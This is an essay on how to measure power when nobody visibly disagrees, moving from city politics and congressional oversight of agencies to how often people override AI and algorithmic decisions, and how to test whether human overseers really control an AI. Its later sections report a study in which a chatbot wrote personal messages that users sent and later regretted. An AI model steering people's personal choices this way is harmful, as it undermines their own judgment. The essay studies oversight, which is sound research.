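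His sample included some fairly obscure issues, such as a land dispute that only a quarter of citizens had heard of. But there was no complete list of the city's issues to sample at random, so he chose issues for which he had survey data, and he thought controversial ones were probably overrepresented. He also acknowledged that administrators might dominate routine decisions, organized groups might dominate uncontroversial spending, and an elite might dominate important decisions by private organizations. His finding that no elite dominated Lawrence therefore doesn't extend to its routine business.

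### Quiet victories around Kansas City

Disagreement can be missing even from the issues that officials remember best. In *Group Involvements in City Politics and Pluralist Theory*, Schumaker (2013) asked 75 councillors and mayors in eight cities in the Kansas City area to describe 73 issues from 2000 to 2007. He chose issues that officials had most often named as controversial or significant. Organized groups played no significant part in 18 of them, such as the Overland Park council's adoption of the city manager's five-year plan of budget cuts. In about another quarter, nearly all the active groups were on the same side.

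Businesses often won in these uncontested cases. National corporations started six of the 73 issues, including proposals for a motor-racing track and a pork-processing plant, and got what they wanted every time. They met no significant opposition on three of the six. Local developers started eight issues and met no organized opposition on five.

A researcher applying the conflict requirement strictly would exclude the three unopposed corporate victories. Barry's distinction shows why that would be too hasty. A city may have wanted a new factory anyway, but the corporation that proposed one also helped decide what the city would build and where. To find out how much difference the corporation made, a researcher would have to ask what the city would otherwise have done with the land. Schumaker used the political scientist Clarence Stone's distinction between "power over" (overcoming opposition)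 and "power to" (getting something done). He credited the unopposed corporations and developers with "power to".

The officials played down the influence of groups. In 69% of their answers they called group pressure irrelevant to how they had voted, and in under 2% they called it very important or decisive. Politicians like to believe that they make up their own minds, so their answers may understate this influence. An official may also not think of a proposal as pressure if he agrees with it.

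### Rich and middle-income Americans

The best-known study of this kind, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. Gilens and Page estimated support for each change among middle-income and affluent people, recorded which major interest groups took sides, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. Middle-income support seemed to matter when considered alone, but it made almost no difference once they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, both of which had substantial effects.

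Gilens and Page pointed out that ordinary citizens can often get what they want without any influence of their own, because affluent people want the same thing. In Barry's terms, these citizens are lucky. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the rich and the middle-income group agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

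A difference that small could easily be due to chance. If a coin toss had decided each of the 185 questions, the rich would have won at least 53% of them about one time in four. Counting who wins disagreements therefore suggests near equality, while the analysis of all 1,779 questions suggests the rich have much more influence.

The two results can differ because they are based on different information. If 90% of the rich and 55% of the middle support a proposal, their majorities agree, so a count of disagreements leaves it out. Gilens and Page include it and check whether proposals like this are adopted more often than those that the middle support just as much but the rich support less. This uses far more evidence, but the two groups' preferences usually rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate. On the 185 questions where majorities differed, the gap in support averaged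 only about eleven percentage points, so many of these disagreements were mild.

Neither analysis covers much routine government, because both rely on questions that pollsters thought worth asking. An obscure tax provision may be worth a great deal to one industry without ever appearing in a survey.

The national data also show how much luck depends on what people want. When only a fifth of affluent Americans supported a change, the government adopted it about 18% of the time. When four-fifths supported it, the figure rose to about 45%, so most changes failed even with strong affluent support. People who wanted no change often got their way because Congress did nothing. A researcher who counted each of those results as a victory for them would overestimate their power.

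## Does silence about a delegated decision show control or its loss?

A city council that lets its engineer choose which streets to repave may go ten years without changing her list. Perhaps she picks the streets the councillors want because she knows they would otherwise change the list, in which case the council still controls it. Or perhaps the councillors stopped reading the list years ago and have lost control, and she picks whatever she likes. The minutes would show ten approvals and no objections either way.

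### Friedrich's rule

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in 1937 about influence that works through caution like the engineer's. His example was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official in the British Foreign Office. Asked privately how much public opinion affected foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one occasion, a dispute over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. But Friedrich pointed out that officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves. Because they avoided policies that would cause trouble, they rarely had to reverse one.

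Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions, and later wrote a chapter on influence and the rule in *Man and His Government* (1963). He wrote in 1937 that if researchers see a person or group get a decision reversed even once, they probably influence many other decisions in the same setting. Crowe's one exception is therefore evidence of the influence he was playing down.

Researchers can use the rule to decide where to look, but they can't tell from one reversal how cautious officials became afterward, since officials may forget an old defeat or dismiss it as a fluke. Friedrich had better evidence from 1914. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, hesitated to say whether Britain would fight Germany beside France and Russia because he believed that announcing it would do so would force the cabinet to resign. This is evidence that an official held back because of the reaction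 he expected, and it would not appear in a list of reversals.

US Steel's influence in Gary worked in a similar way, but it kept anyone from raising the pollution issue. When a decision is delegated, somebody does decide, and the researcher has to work out whose wishes the decision reflects.

### From what people do to what they want

Herbert Simon explained in 1953 why the rule makes power hard to study by observation. He treated power as a kind of causation, in which A's behaviour changes B's. Normally an observer can check whose behaviour came first. But if B acts on a forecast of what A would do, B acts first. If the forecast is good, A never has to act, and the observer sees B apparently acting alone.

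Dahl's 1957 measure has this problem because he made it a condition of power that A's act come before B's response. Suppose the engineer leaves Elm Street off her list because she expects the council to object. Let A's act be a councillor's speech against repaving the street. She would leave it out with or without the speech, so *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 1. The measure is therefore zero, even though she would repave the street if the council wanted her to.

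Dahl's student Jack Nagel argued in 1968 that Dahl's conditions screened out this kind of influence. In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), he defined power as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Under this definition, a researcher studying Elm Street would compare what the engineer does if the council wants the street left alone with what she does if the council wants it repaved. The chance that she leaves it out is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the difference of 1 is the highest possible.

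Dahl adopted this change in 1976, and Baldwin considers it the only fundamental revision of the definition in six editions of Dahl's textbook. A preference is different from an intention. Baldwin thinks the word "get" in Dahl's original definition already implied that A acts on purpose, although Dahl's measure ignored intention. Under Nagel's definition, A can have power without intending or doing anything. A councillor who would be annoyed to see Elm Street dug up may have some power over the list even if she never says so.

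But B has to guess what A wants, and may guess wrong. In 1170 four knights killed Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, after Henry II had raged against him. If the king didn't want Becket dead, his outburst still led to the murder, but because the knights mistook his wishes. Researchers therefore need to know both what A wanted and what B thought A wanted.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

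Legislatures delegate far more than city councils do. The United States Congress leaves many decisions to agencies and overrules few of them. Some scholars took this as a sign that the agencies had escaped congressional control. Hearings were rare, Congress approved budgets and appointments with little discussion, and its members often knew little about what the agencies did.

Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, tested this view on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection laws. They had presented the argument and main results a year earlier in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. During the 1970s the FTC brought antitrust suits against the biggest oil and cereal companies, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 many people thought the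 agency was out of control. The Senate held hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress halted the rule on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations.

Weingast and Moran argued that Congress had quieter ways to control an agency than public hearings. Its committees could reward the agency through the budget and influence appointments before confirmation hearings, while their staff kept in touch with the agency informally. Public hearings took a lot of time, so Congress saved them for punishing agencies that misbehaved, and it would seldom need them if agencies feared the punishment. One would therefore expect few hearings whether or not Congress was in control.

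To tell these possibilities apart, the two economists first measured what senators wanted, using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scored members of Congress on their votes. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters, with higher-scoring senators more likely to support an active commission. Weingast and Moran then compared the scores of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with the kinds of case the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976.

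The commission's choice of cases followed the subcommittee's preferences. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under the Truth in Lending Act, a consumer law about the cost of credit, and a smaller share came under older laws such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. The history of the commission's rulemaking also suggests that it was following Congress. Most of the rulemaking that angered Congress in 1979 had begun in Congress or after pressure from it, and as late as 1977 Congress was criticizing the commission for moving too slowly.

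This is much better evidence than a count of hearings, but it leaves room for other explanations. The Truth in Lending Act became law only in 1968, so the FTC could not have brought such cases in the first years of the study, whatever senators wanted. Some of the later growth may reflect the new law. Congress passed that law, but a law is an open instruction, not the quiet influence that Weingast and Moran were looking for. The consumer movement could also have pushed both the senators and the commissioners in the same direction.

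A sharper test came just after the data ended. Only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before, and its ADA score then fell much further than the whole Senate's.

| Average ADA score | 1977 | 1979 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee | 57 | 26 | −31 |
| Subcommittee chairman | 50 | 32 | −18 |
| Whole Senate | 46 | 38 | −8 |

If a change in national opinion had caused the subcommittee's whole drop, the rest of the Senate would probably have moved more than it did. The subcommittee's change therefore helps show whom the FTC followed. Weingast and Moran attribute the change to turnover in members, but the new members were already there in 1977, so something else must explain at least part of the drop over the next two years.

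The FTC did not follow the subcommittee immediately. Weingast and Moran attribute the 1979 clash to the many proceedings already under way and perhaps to the stubbornness of the new chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had helped write much of the earlier consumer legislation as a Senate aide. Their estimates implied that the share of Truth in Lending cases should fall sharply. A drop would be hard to interpret, because Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and appointed a new chairman who wanted a less active commission.

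The political scientist Terry Moe criticized this line of research in 1987. According to the study notes *Moe: Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy*, he argued that its supporters assumed Congress had control and then illustrated how that control might work, which shows only that control is possible. He also thought they paid too much attention to Congress relative to other institutions. The FTC's history supports this second criticism. President Richard Nixon appointed two reforming chairmen in 1970, so some of the new consumer cases may have been due to him.

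Moe's objection about possibility applies fully to the argument about rare hearings, but less to the statistics, which could have turned out the other way. His objection about other institutions also applies to the statistics. If the president and the subcommittee wanted the same change, the FTC's cases would follow the subcommittee's wishes even if the commissioners cared only about the president's. To tell whose wishes the FTC followed, a researcher needs years in which the president and the subcommittee wanted different things. This is Polsby's point about conflict, although the two need not have quarrelled in public.

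### Waiting for complaints

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered another reason for the lack of hearings by distinguishing two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations on its own initiative by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and steps in when they complain.

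McCubbins and Schwartz thought members of Congress would usually prefer fire alarms, which rely on complaints from outside, to patrols, in which Congress itself checks a sample of what agencies do. On patrol, members spend time on matters that no voter objects to, and their sample may miss violations that voters care about. With fire alarms, other people do much of the searching, and members get credit for helping those who complain. A Congress that seems to neglect its agencies may therefore have chosen a form of supervision that takes less of its own time and effort.

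When Congress delegates a decision to an agency, silence is evidence of good conduct only if people would have complained about bad conduct. Suppose somebody complains 80% of the time when the agency departs from what Congress wants, and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Silence is then nearly five times as likely if the agency has done what Congress wants (95% against 20%). But if the decisions are so technical that people notice and complain about only 10% of the departures, silence is about as likely either way (95% against 90%).

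The people who complain may not want what Congress wants. A cereal company facing an antitrust suit knows about it and can afford lawyers, while shoppers who pay a few cents too much for cereal may never hear about a suit the FTC decided not to bring. An agency that wants to avoid complaints would then be gentler on cereal companies than a fully informed Congress might like.

### A watched agent and an unwatched one

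A simple model shows how the same silence can follow very different outcomes. Policies lie on a line, which might represent how strictly an agency regulates advertising. The principal, who delegates the decision, wants 0, and the agent, who makes it, wants 10. Reversing a decision takes the principal time and trouble, so it is worth doing only if the result is more than 4 away from 0.

An agent who knows that the principal is watching chooses 4, the closest she can get to her preferred 10 without being overruled. An agent whose principal isn't watching chooses 10. Neither principal objects, because the first sees the result and tolerates it, while the second never sees it. In a count like Dahl's, both agents would get credit for a successful proposal.

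Now suppose an election replaces the people in charge, and the principal now wants 3. The watched agent moves to 7, the furthest she can go, while the unwatched agent stays at 10. Still no one objects, but only the watched agent has responded to the change. A researcher can therefore look for control by changing what the principal wants, or finding a case where it changed, and checking whether the outcome moves with it.

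The principal controls the watched agent even though it never gets exactly what it wants. When the principal wants 0, its power to reverse the agent's decision brings the outcome down from 10 to 4. The outcome stays at 4 because using that power is burdensome. Agreement doesn't prove control, however. An unwatched agent who happens to want 0 gives the principal exactly what it wants, but Barry would call this luck, since the agent would still choose 0 if the principal wanted 3.

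| Agent | Outcome if the principal wants 0 | Outcome if the principal wants 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Watched, wants 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Unwatched, wants 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unwatched, happens to want 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unwatched, wants to do whatever the principal wants | 0 | 3 |

The last agent responds out of loyalty. On Nagel's definition, the principal has power over the outcome because its preference causes that outcome. But the principal may have no way to stop the agent if her loyalty fades. Changing only the principal's wishes can't distinguish loyalty from fear of reversal, so a researcher who cares about the difference also has to ask what would happen if the agent disobeyed.

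The principal doesn't have to watch all the time. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step between the outcome and 10. Choosing 4 costs her 6 points. If she chooses 10 and nobody looks, she loses nothing, but if the principal inspects the decision, it changes the outcome to 0, which costs her 10, and also imposes a penalty worth 20. With a probability *q* of inspection, choosing 10 costs her 30*q* on average. She will choose 4 whenever

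30*q* > 6,

which means whenever *q* is above 0.2. A principal that inspects a quarter of the decisions would therefore get 4 every time and never find anything to reverse. Without the penalty it would have to inspect more than 60% of them. This is Weingast and Moran's argument about hearings in miniature, and it depends on the agent believing that the penalty is real.

### What the test needs

The agent has to know when the principal's wishes change. If the new councillors want more repaving in the suburbs but never tell the engineer, her list will stay the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that she ignores them. The principal also needs a way to learn what the agent did, either by inspecting decisions or by hearing complaints from people who understand them.

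Control that depends on fear of reversal also requires the principal to have a credible power to reverse the decision. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that an account of power should include the cost of using it, and Baldwin notes that Dahl had welcomed this as an important addition. In the model, the principal accepts anything up to 4 because reversal is costly. If the cost rises and the principal starts to accept anything up to 6, the watched agent moves from 4 to 6 and the unwatched agent doesn't move, although nobody's wishes have changed. A change in the cost of reversal can therefore serve as a second test of control.

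American courts have several times changed how hard it is for elected officials to control agencies. After the 1979 clash, Congress gave itself a legislative veto over the FTC, a power to cancel a rule without passing a new law. In 1983 the Supreme Court held legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Wiseman and Wright argue in *Chevron, State Farm, and the Impact of Judicial Doctrine on Bureaucratic Policymaking* (2018) that two other rulings substantially weakened Congress's and the president's control of agencies, and that the leading theories had not accounted for them. In *State Farm* (1983), the Court required an agency to give good reasons for cancelling a safety rule, which makes it harder for a new president's appointees to undo their predecessors' work. In *Chevron* (1984), it told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, even if they would have read the law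 differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

The change in the principal's wishes must also be independent of the agent. An agent can persuade the principal to want something new, as officials in Lawrence may have done with citizens over the airport. A principal can also, like Dahl's chameleon, find out what the agent plans to do and then claim to have wanted it all along. Retirements, deaths and elections usually make better tests, because the agent seldom causes them. Even then, the researcher should check that the wish changed before the decision did, and that whatever changed the principal's mind didn't also change the agent's.

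### Wrong answers in both directions

An outcome can stay the same when the principal's wish changes, even if the principal has plenty of power. Suppose the wish moves from 6 to 8. A watched agent who wants 10 can choose 10 both times, because it is within 4 of either wish. Her decision doesn't change, and neither does the unwatched agent's, so the test can't tell the two agents apart. If the wish had moved from 6 to 3, the watched agent would have gone from 10 to 7. A researcher who finds no response therefore has to ask whether the change was large enough, and in the right direction, to make the agent's preferred decision risky.

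Delays can also look like a loss of control, because an agency may need years to finish its existing cases and start different ones. This makes Weingast and Moran's explanation of the 1979 clash reasonable, but a researcher could use the same explanation for any agency that fails to respond. Deciding in advance how long a response should take helps. If new rules normally take three years, delay alone probably doesn't explain why an agency is still following the old policy after six.

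The opposite mistake is to see control where the agent responds only in ways the principal can easily check. The FTC could please the subcommittee by bringing more Truth in Lending cases, but choose small, easy ones and leave the largest lenders alone. The share of cases would follow the senators' wishes, but the effect on lenders might not. A researcher could look for this by examining the size of the firms and the penalties as well as the number of cases.

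Finally, an agent may respond to one kind of wish and ignore another. The engineer might move a street up her list whenever the council wants it repaved sooner, but always use the same expensive asphalt because no councillor knows enough to question it. A researcher who tests only the order of the streets will conclude that the council is in control. She would have to test the choice of asphalt separately, perhaps by checking whether it changed after the council cut the budget or a retired road builder won a seat.

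## How often do people visibly disagree with decisions made by AI?

No known dataset measures what share of a society's decisions AI makes, so the claim that AI makes most of them, or soon will, is a supposition. It also isn't clear how anyone would test it. Suppose a bank's software rejects 10,000 loan applications because they score below a cutoff the directors chose. A researcher could count this as 10,000 decisions by the software or one by the directors. She would also have to count the decisions people made without any software, and nobody keeps a list of those.

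The AI company Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 "tool calls", single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by software agents built on its Claude models. Nearly half were in software engineering. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of all the calls. But Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic often couldn't see whether somebody reviewed the work later. Counting single actions also gives extra weight to jobs that take many small steps.

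It is easier to measure how often people override a particular system, meaning that they reject or change its decisions or recommendations. The rate still depends on what the researcher counts as one decision and as disagreement. Records of overrides exist for a coding tool, a chatbot, bail courts, job centres and police forces. Rates in medicine or insurance could be quite different.

### Permission prompts and plans

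Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that users reject 3% of these permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

Anthropic gives neither a sample size nor a period for these figures. It published them while announcing that new sessions on several subscription plans would by default no longer ask about each action, so it had a reason to stress how rarely users object. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% is too large to ignore. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic says, while a plan sets the direction of the work and gives the user more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan may also express only mild disagreement, if the user just wants one more step added.

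A low rate per prompt can also hide a good deal of disagreement per task. If a task needs ten approvals and each has an independent 3% chance of rejection, the chance of at least one rejection is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

So users would object at least once in about a quarter of such tasks. Real rejections are probably not independent, since a user who dislikes one command may dislike the next, but the same behaviour can still produce a rate of 3% when counted by command or 26% when counted by task.

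Counts of approvals and rejections leave out actions that nobody was asked to approve. In its study of agents, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Users can also interrupt Claude Code while it is working. New users did so in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before Claude stops), and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic thinks this is because experienced users have stopped approving every step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but people who go on to use a tool hundreds of times may have differed from other users from the start.

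Counting every interruption of an AI as an objection to its decision would exaggerate how much people disagree, because users also interrupt for other reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

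### Messages people send as written

People also accept a lot from AI where no approval system records it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential", because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they did afterwards.

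To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models do most of the reading. One Claude model filtered out conversations that had little relevance to the question, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the model's ratings in a test were within one level of human ratings. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since rating a moderate case as mild still counts as a match.

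Severe cases were rare. In its own summary of the study, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate cases were much more common, at about 1 in 113 for actions. Rates also varied widely by topic. In the paper, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

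The cases about actions are the closest to delegated decisions, because people were letting the AI settle what they should do or say. Most often, Claude wrote a complete script, and the usual subject was a personal relationship. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages in full and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send them verbatim or with small changes, then came back for the next one, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. They occasionally pushed back, more than people who asked Claude for moral verdicts, but acceptance was much more common.

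Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many later expressed regret in the same conversation, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Overall, about 1 in 5,600 conversations (0.018%) contained signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way. That is roughly one for every 50 conversations with at least moderate potential to distort people's actions.

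The other forty-nine people were not necessarily satisfied, because the researchers could detect regret only if someone returned to the same conversation and expressed it. They also couldn't see who had used a script and been happy with the result, or who had read it and thrown it away. The study is good evidence that some people hand over personal decisions and later wish they hadn't, but it can't show what share of users send the scripts or how many of those who do regret it.

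Disagreement can also appear in ratings. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were below average where people seemed to have acted, or judged something, against their own values, partly because the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. Someone's approval of a message when they accept it may therefore be a poor guide to what they will think of it a week later.

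### Judges who overrule the score

In many American courts, a judge deciding on bail sees a score estimating how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit another crime if released. The score usually comes with a recommendation, which the judge does not have to follow.

Judges often override algorithmic recommendations in pretrial decisions. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges overrode the tool for 12% of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining. The overall rate of disagreement would therefore depend heavily on the mix of cases. If 90% of recommendations were for release, judges would override about 16% of all recommendations. If half were for release, they would override 33%, even with the same override rate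 for each group.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the study behind these figures, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also tested whether the overrides were any good. They had to develop a method for this because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The frequent overrides show that judges were willing to use their own judgment, but in this court system doing so seldom made their predictions more accurate.

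Agreement can also fade, as it did in Kentucky. A study by law professor Megan Stevenson, cited in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state first made the scores mandatory. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

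In Kentucky, the scores came with a presumption that defendants at low or moderate risk would be released without money bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge overruled that presumption about two-thirds of the time. Release rates for these defendants rose only from 63% to 67%, while full compliance would have raised them by 37 points. Kentucky's judges were often harsher than the tool, whereas the judges studied by Angelova and her colleagues released many people whom the tool would have detained.

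The average rate at which judges disagree with a tool can also hide large differences between them. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70%.

### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

Two European systems had far fewer overrides. Both were much simpler than Claude, since they gave fixed weights to questionnaire answers, but the officials using them were in a similar position because they saw a result and were asked to accept or change it.

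In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. A program calculated each person's group from 24 pieces of information, and a clerk could accept or override the result. According to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. They mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they also feared what their supervisors might do if somebody later questioned a decision.

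Many job centres were dissatisfied with the system despite that rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of them called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Clerks could also disagree without recording an override. AlgorithmWatch reports that some decisions may have been adjusted to suit the unemployed person's expectations. If a clerk did this by recording different answers, the computer would produce the result she wanted, and she would appear in the statistics as agreeing with it.

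Visible opposition came mainly from outside the job centres. Campaigners sued for information about the scoring rules, and the state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The country's human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. In 2018 the court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use, and Poland withdrew the system the following year. They all contested the rule behind the decisions, so a count of individual overrides would not include their opposition.

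Spain's police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. The score helps determine how much protection she gets. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report, says that police accepted the scores about 95% of the time, although officers are trained to overrule the program if the evidence warrants it.

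The 95% figure appears in several places but may come from a single measurement. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, takes it from a 2014 study. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* apparently does too. Eticas also describes the figure in two different ways, first as the share of scores left unchanged and later as the share of officers who chose not to change the score. If every officer changed one score in twenty, 95% of scores would be unchanged, but no officer would have accepted every score.

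AlgorithmWatch adds that officers could raise a score if they saw a higher risk. If they could not also lower it, the 5% would leave out cases where an officer thought the score was too high. In January 2025, after criticism that some women with low scores had suffered further violence, the Spanish government announced a new version that can no longer label a woman as facing no risk.

### Why people seldom override

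A high approval rate alone can't establish automation bias, though people often explain high rates this way. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated answer without checking it properly, even when there is reason to doubt it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reject 30. Both approve 97%, but the careful reviewer finds all the wrong ones, while the careless reviewer picks 30 at random and on average catches about one.

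| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 970 | 970 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 30 | about 1 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | about 29 |

Both reviewers approve 97% of recommendations. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to find out, independently of the reviewers, which recommendations were wrong. She could, for instance, have specialists re-examine a random sample of approvals and rejections without telling them which were which.

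A reliable system should have few overrides. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have intervened less because there was less to correct, or because their trust grew faster than Claude Code improved. We can't tell which from the two averages.

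The choice may also be too trivial to argue about. A programmer who approves a command to list the files in a folder gives up very little, and the command could do too little harm to be worth checking. But Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands out of habit. A researcher could test this by comparing how readily people approve trivial and important commands. If there is no difference, triviality can't be the whole explanation.

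Officials with too many cases may approve results they would question if they had more time. The Polish clerks are an example, and Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish police become less willing to question VioGén as their workload grows. Comparing how often the same officers question VioGén in busy and quiet weeks would help test this, provided the cases were similar, because the program's accuracy presumably doesn't change with workload.

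Overriding can also be risky for the person who does it. If a clerk overrides the computer and the result is bad, she can't defend herself by saying that she followed it. The best evidence of this comes from bail courts. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She thinks this fits the idea that judges are less liable for mistakes when they follow a recommendation.

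*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article from the same bank, points out that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Better information alone would not explain this effect. So Kentucky's judges could overrule the tool often and still be influenced by it.

Elections affect agreement too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Soon afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges probably saw releasing someone against the tool's advice as riskier while voters were paying attention, rather than trusting the tool more for just a few weeks.

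Finally, some people affected by a decision cannot override it. Poland's clerks could override the computer's decisions, but the unemployed people affected had no right to challenge them or demand that a person review them. Many complained anyway under general administrative law, but a record of clerks' overrides doesn't include those complaints. If the clerks had also been unable to override decisions, the override rate would have been zero, however many decisions they thought were wrong.

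## What can the absence of disagreement tell us about human influence over AI?

Suppose a city housing office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 applications for rent support in a year. Staff may override any decision. They override 50, and all 50 overrides stand. A researcher who studies power only through open disagreements would therefore have 50 cases, and the staff won all of them.

She then uses blind re-decision, asking staff to decide a random sample of 400 applications from the files without seeing the AI's answers. Staff reach a different answer from the AI in 60 cases, or 15%. Her best estimate for the whole year is therefore 1,500 disagreements, though with sampling error the number could plausibly be between about 1,150 and 1,850. If all 50 overrides were among the 1,500, only about 3% of the disagreements became visible.

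| What staff would have decided alone | Decisions | Whose answer stood |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the AI | 8,500 | Both |
| Something different, and they overrode the AI | 50 | The staff's |
| Something different, but they let it pass | 1,450 | The AI's |

Staff won all 50 of their open conflicts with the AI. But their answers differed from the AI's in 1,500 cases, and the AI's answer prevailed in the other 1,450. Staff also got the answer they would have chosen in another 8,500 cases, but that was luck in Barry's sense, because the AI would have given the same answer without them.

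The 50 overrides show that staff can reverse a decision when they try, but not how often they tried or whether they chose only cases that nobody would argue about. Dahl asked for a fair sample of decisions in which preferences differ, and these 50 are not one. Blind re-decision comes closer, because staff write down what they would do before they have a chance to keep quiet about a disagreement.

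### Is a different answer an objection?

Two officials often disagree about the same file, so some of the 15% disagreement between the AI and the staff may have little to do with AI. To check, the researcher can have two officials judge each sampled file separately. If they disagree in 12% of cases, the AI differs from the staff only slightly more than the staff differ among themselves. If they disagree in 2%, most of the 15% needs another explanation.

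The direction of the differences matters too. Suppose that in 55 of the 60 cases the AI refused someone staff would have accepted, and in the other five it did the reverse. Over the year, that would mean about 1,250 more refusals before any overrides. If the 60 cases had split evenly, the office would have helped as many people as before, though not the same people.

An official whose answer differs from the AI's might also change her mind after learning its reasons, such as a second income it had noticed on page nine. So the researcher shows staff the AI's answer and reasons in the 60 cases, and they accept its answer in 40. The remaining 20 are considered objections, and they suggest a total of about 500 in the year. The 50 overrides would be 10% of that total, not 3%.

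But some of those 40 officials may have given way out of deference. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, proposes a way to check, which is to send human overseers cases they ought to flag and see whether they do. For example, a researcher could slip in 100 files where the AI's answer plainly breaks a rule. If staff catch only 30, their agreement in other cases is weak evidence of independent judgment. A reply to the post points out that such tests concentrate on errors that are easy to think up. They also miss institutional failures that happen after somebody spots an error, such as responding slowly or not acting for fear of liability.

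The AI may also be right. Most of the bail judges described earlier made worse predictions when they overrode the algorithm, and the housing staff might do no better. If specialists reviewed the 60 disputed files and sided with the AI in 45, that would be a good reason not to override it more often, but it wouldn't give the staff any more influence over those 45 decisions. How good the decisions are is a separate question from who shapes them, and a city might sensibly accept less influence for its staff in return for fewer mistakes.

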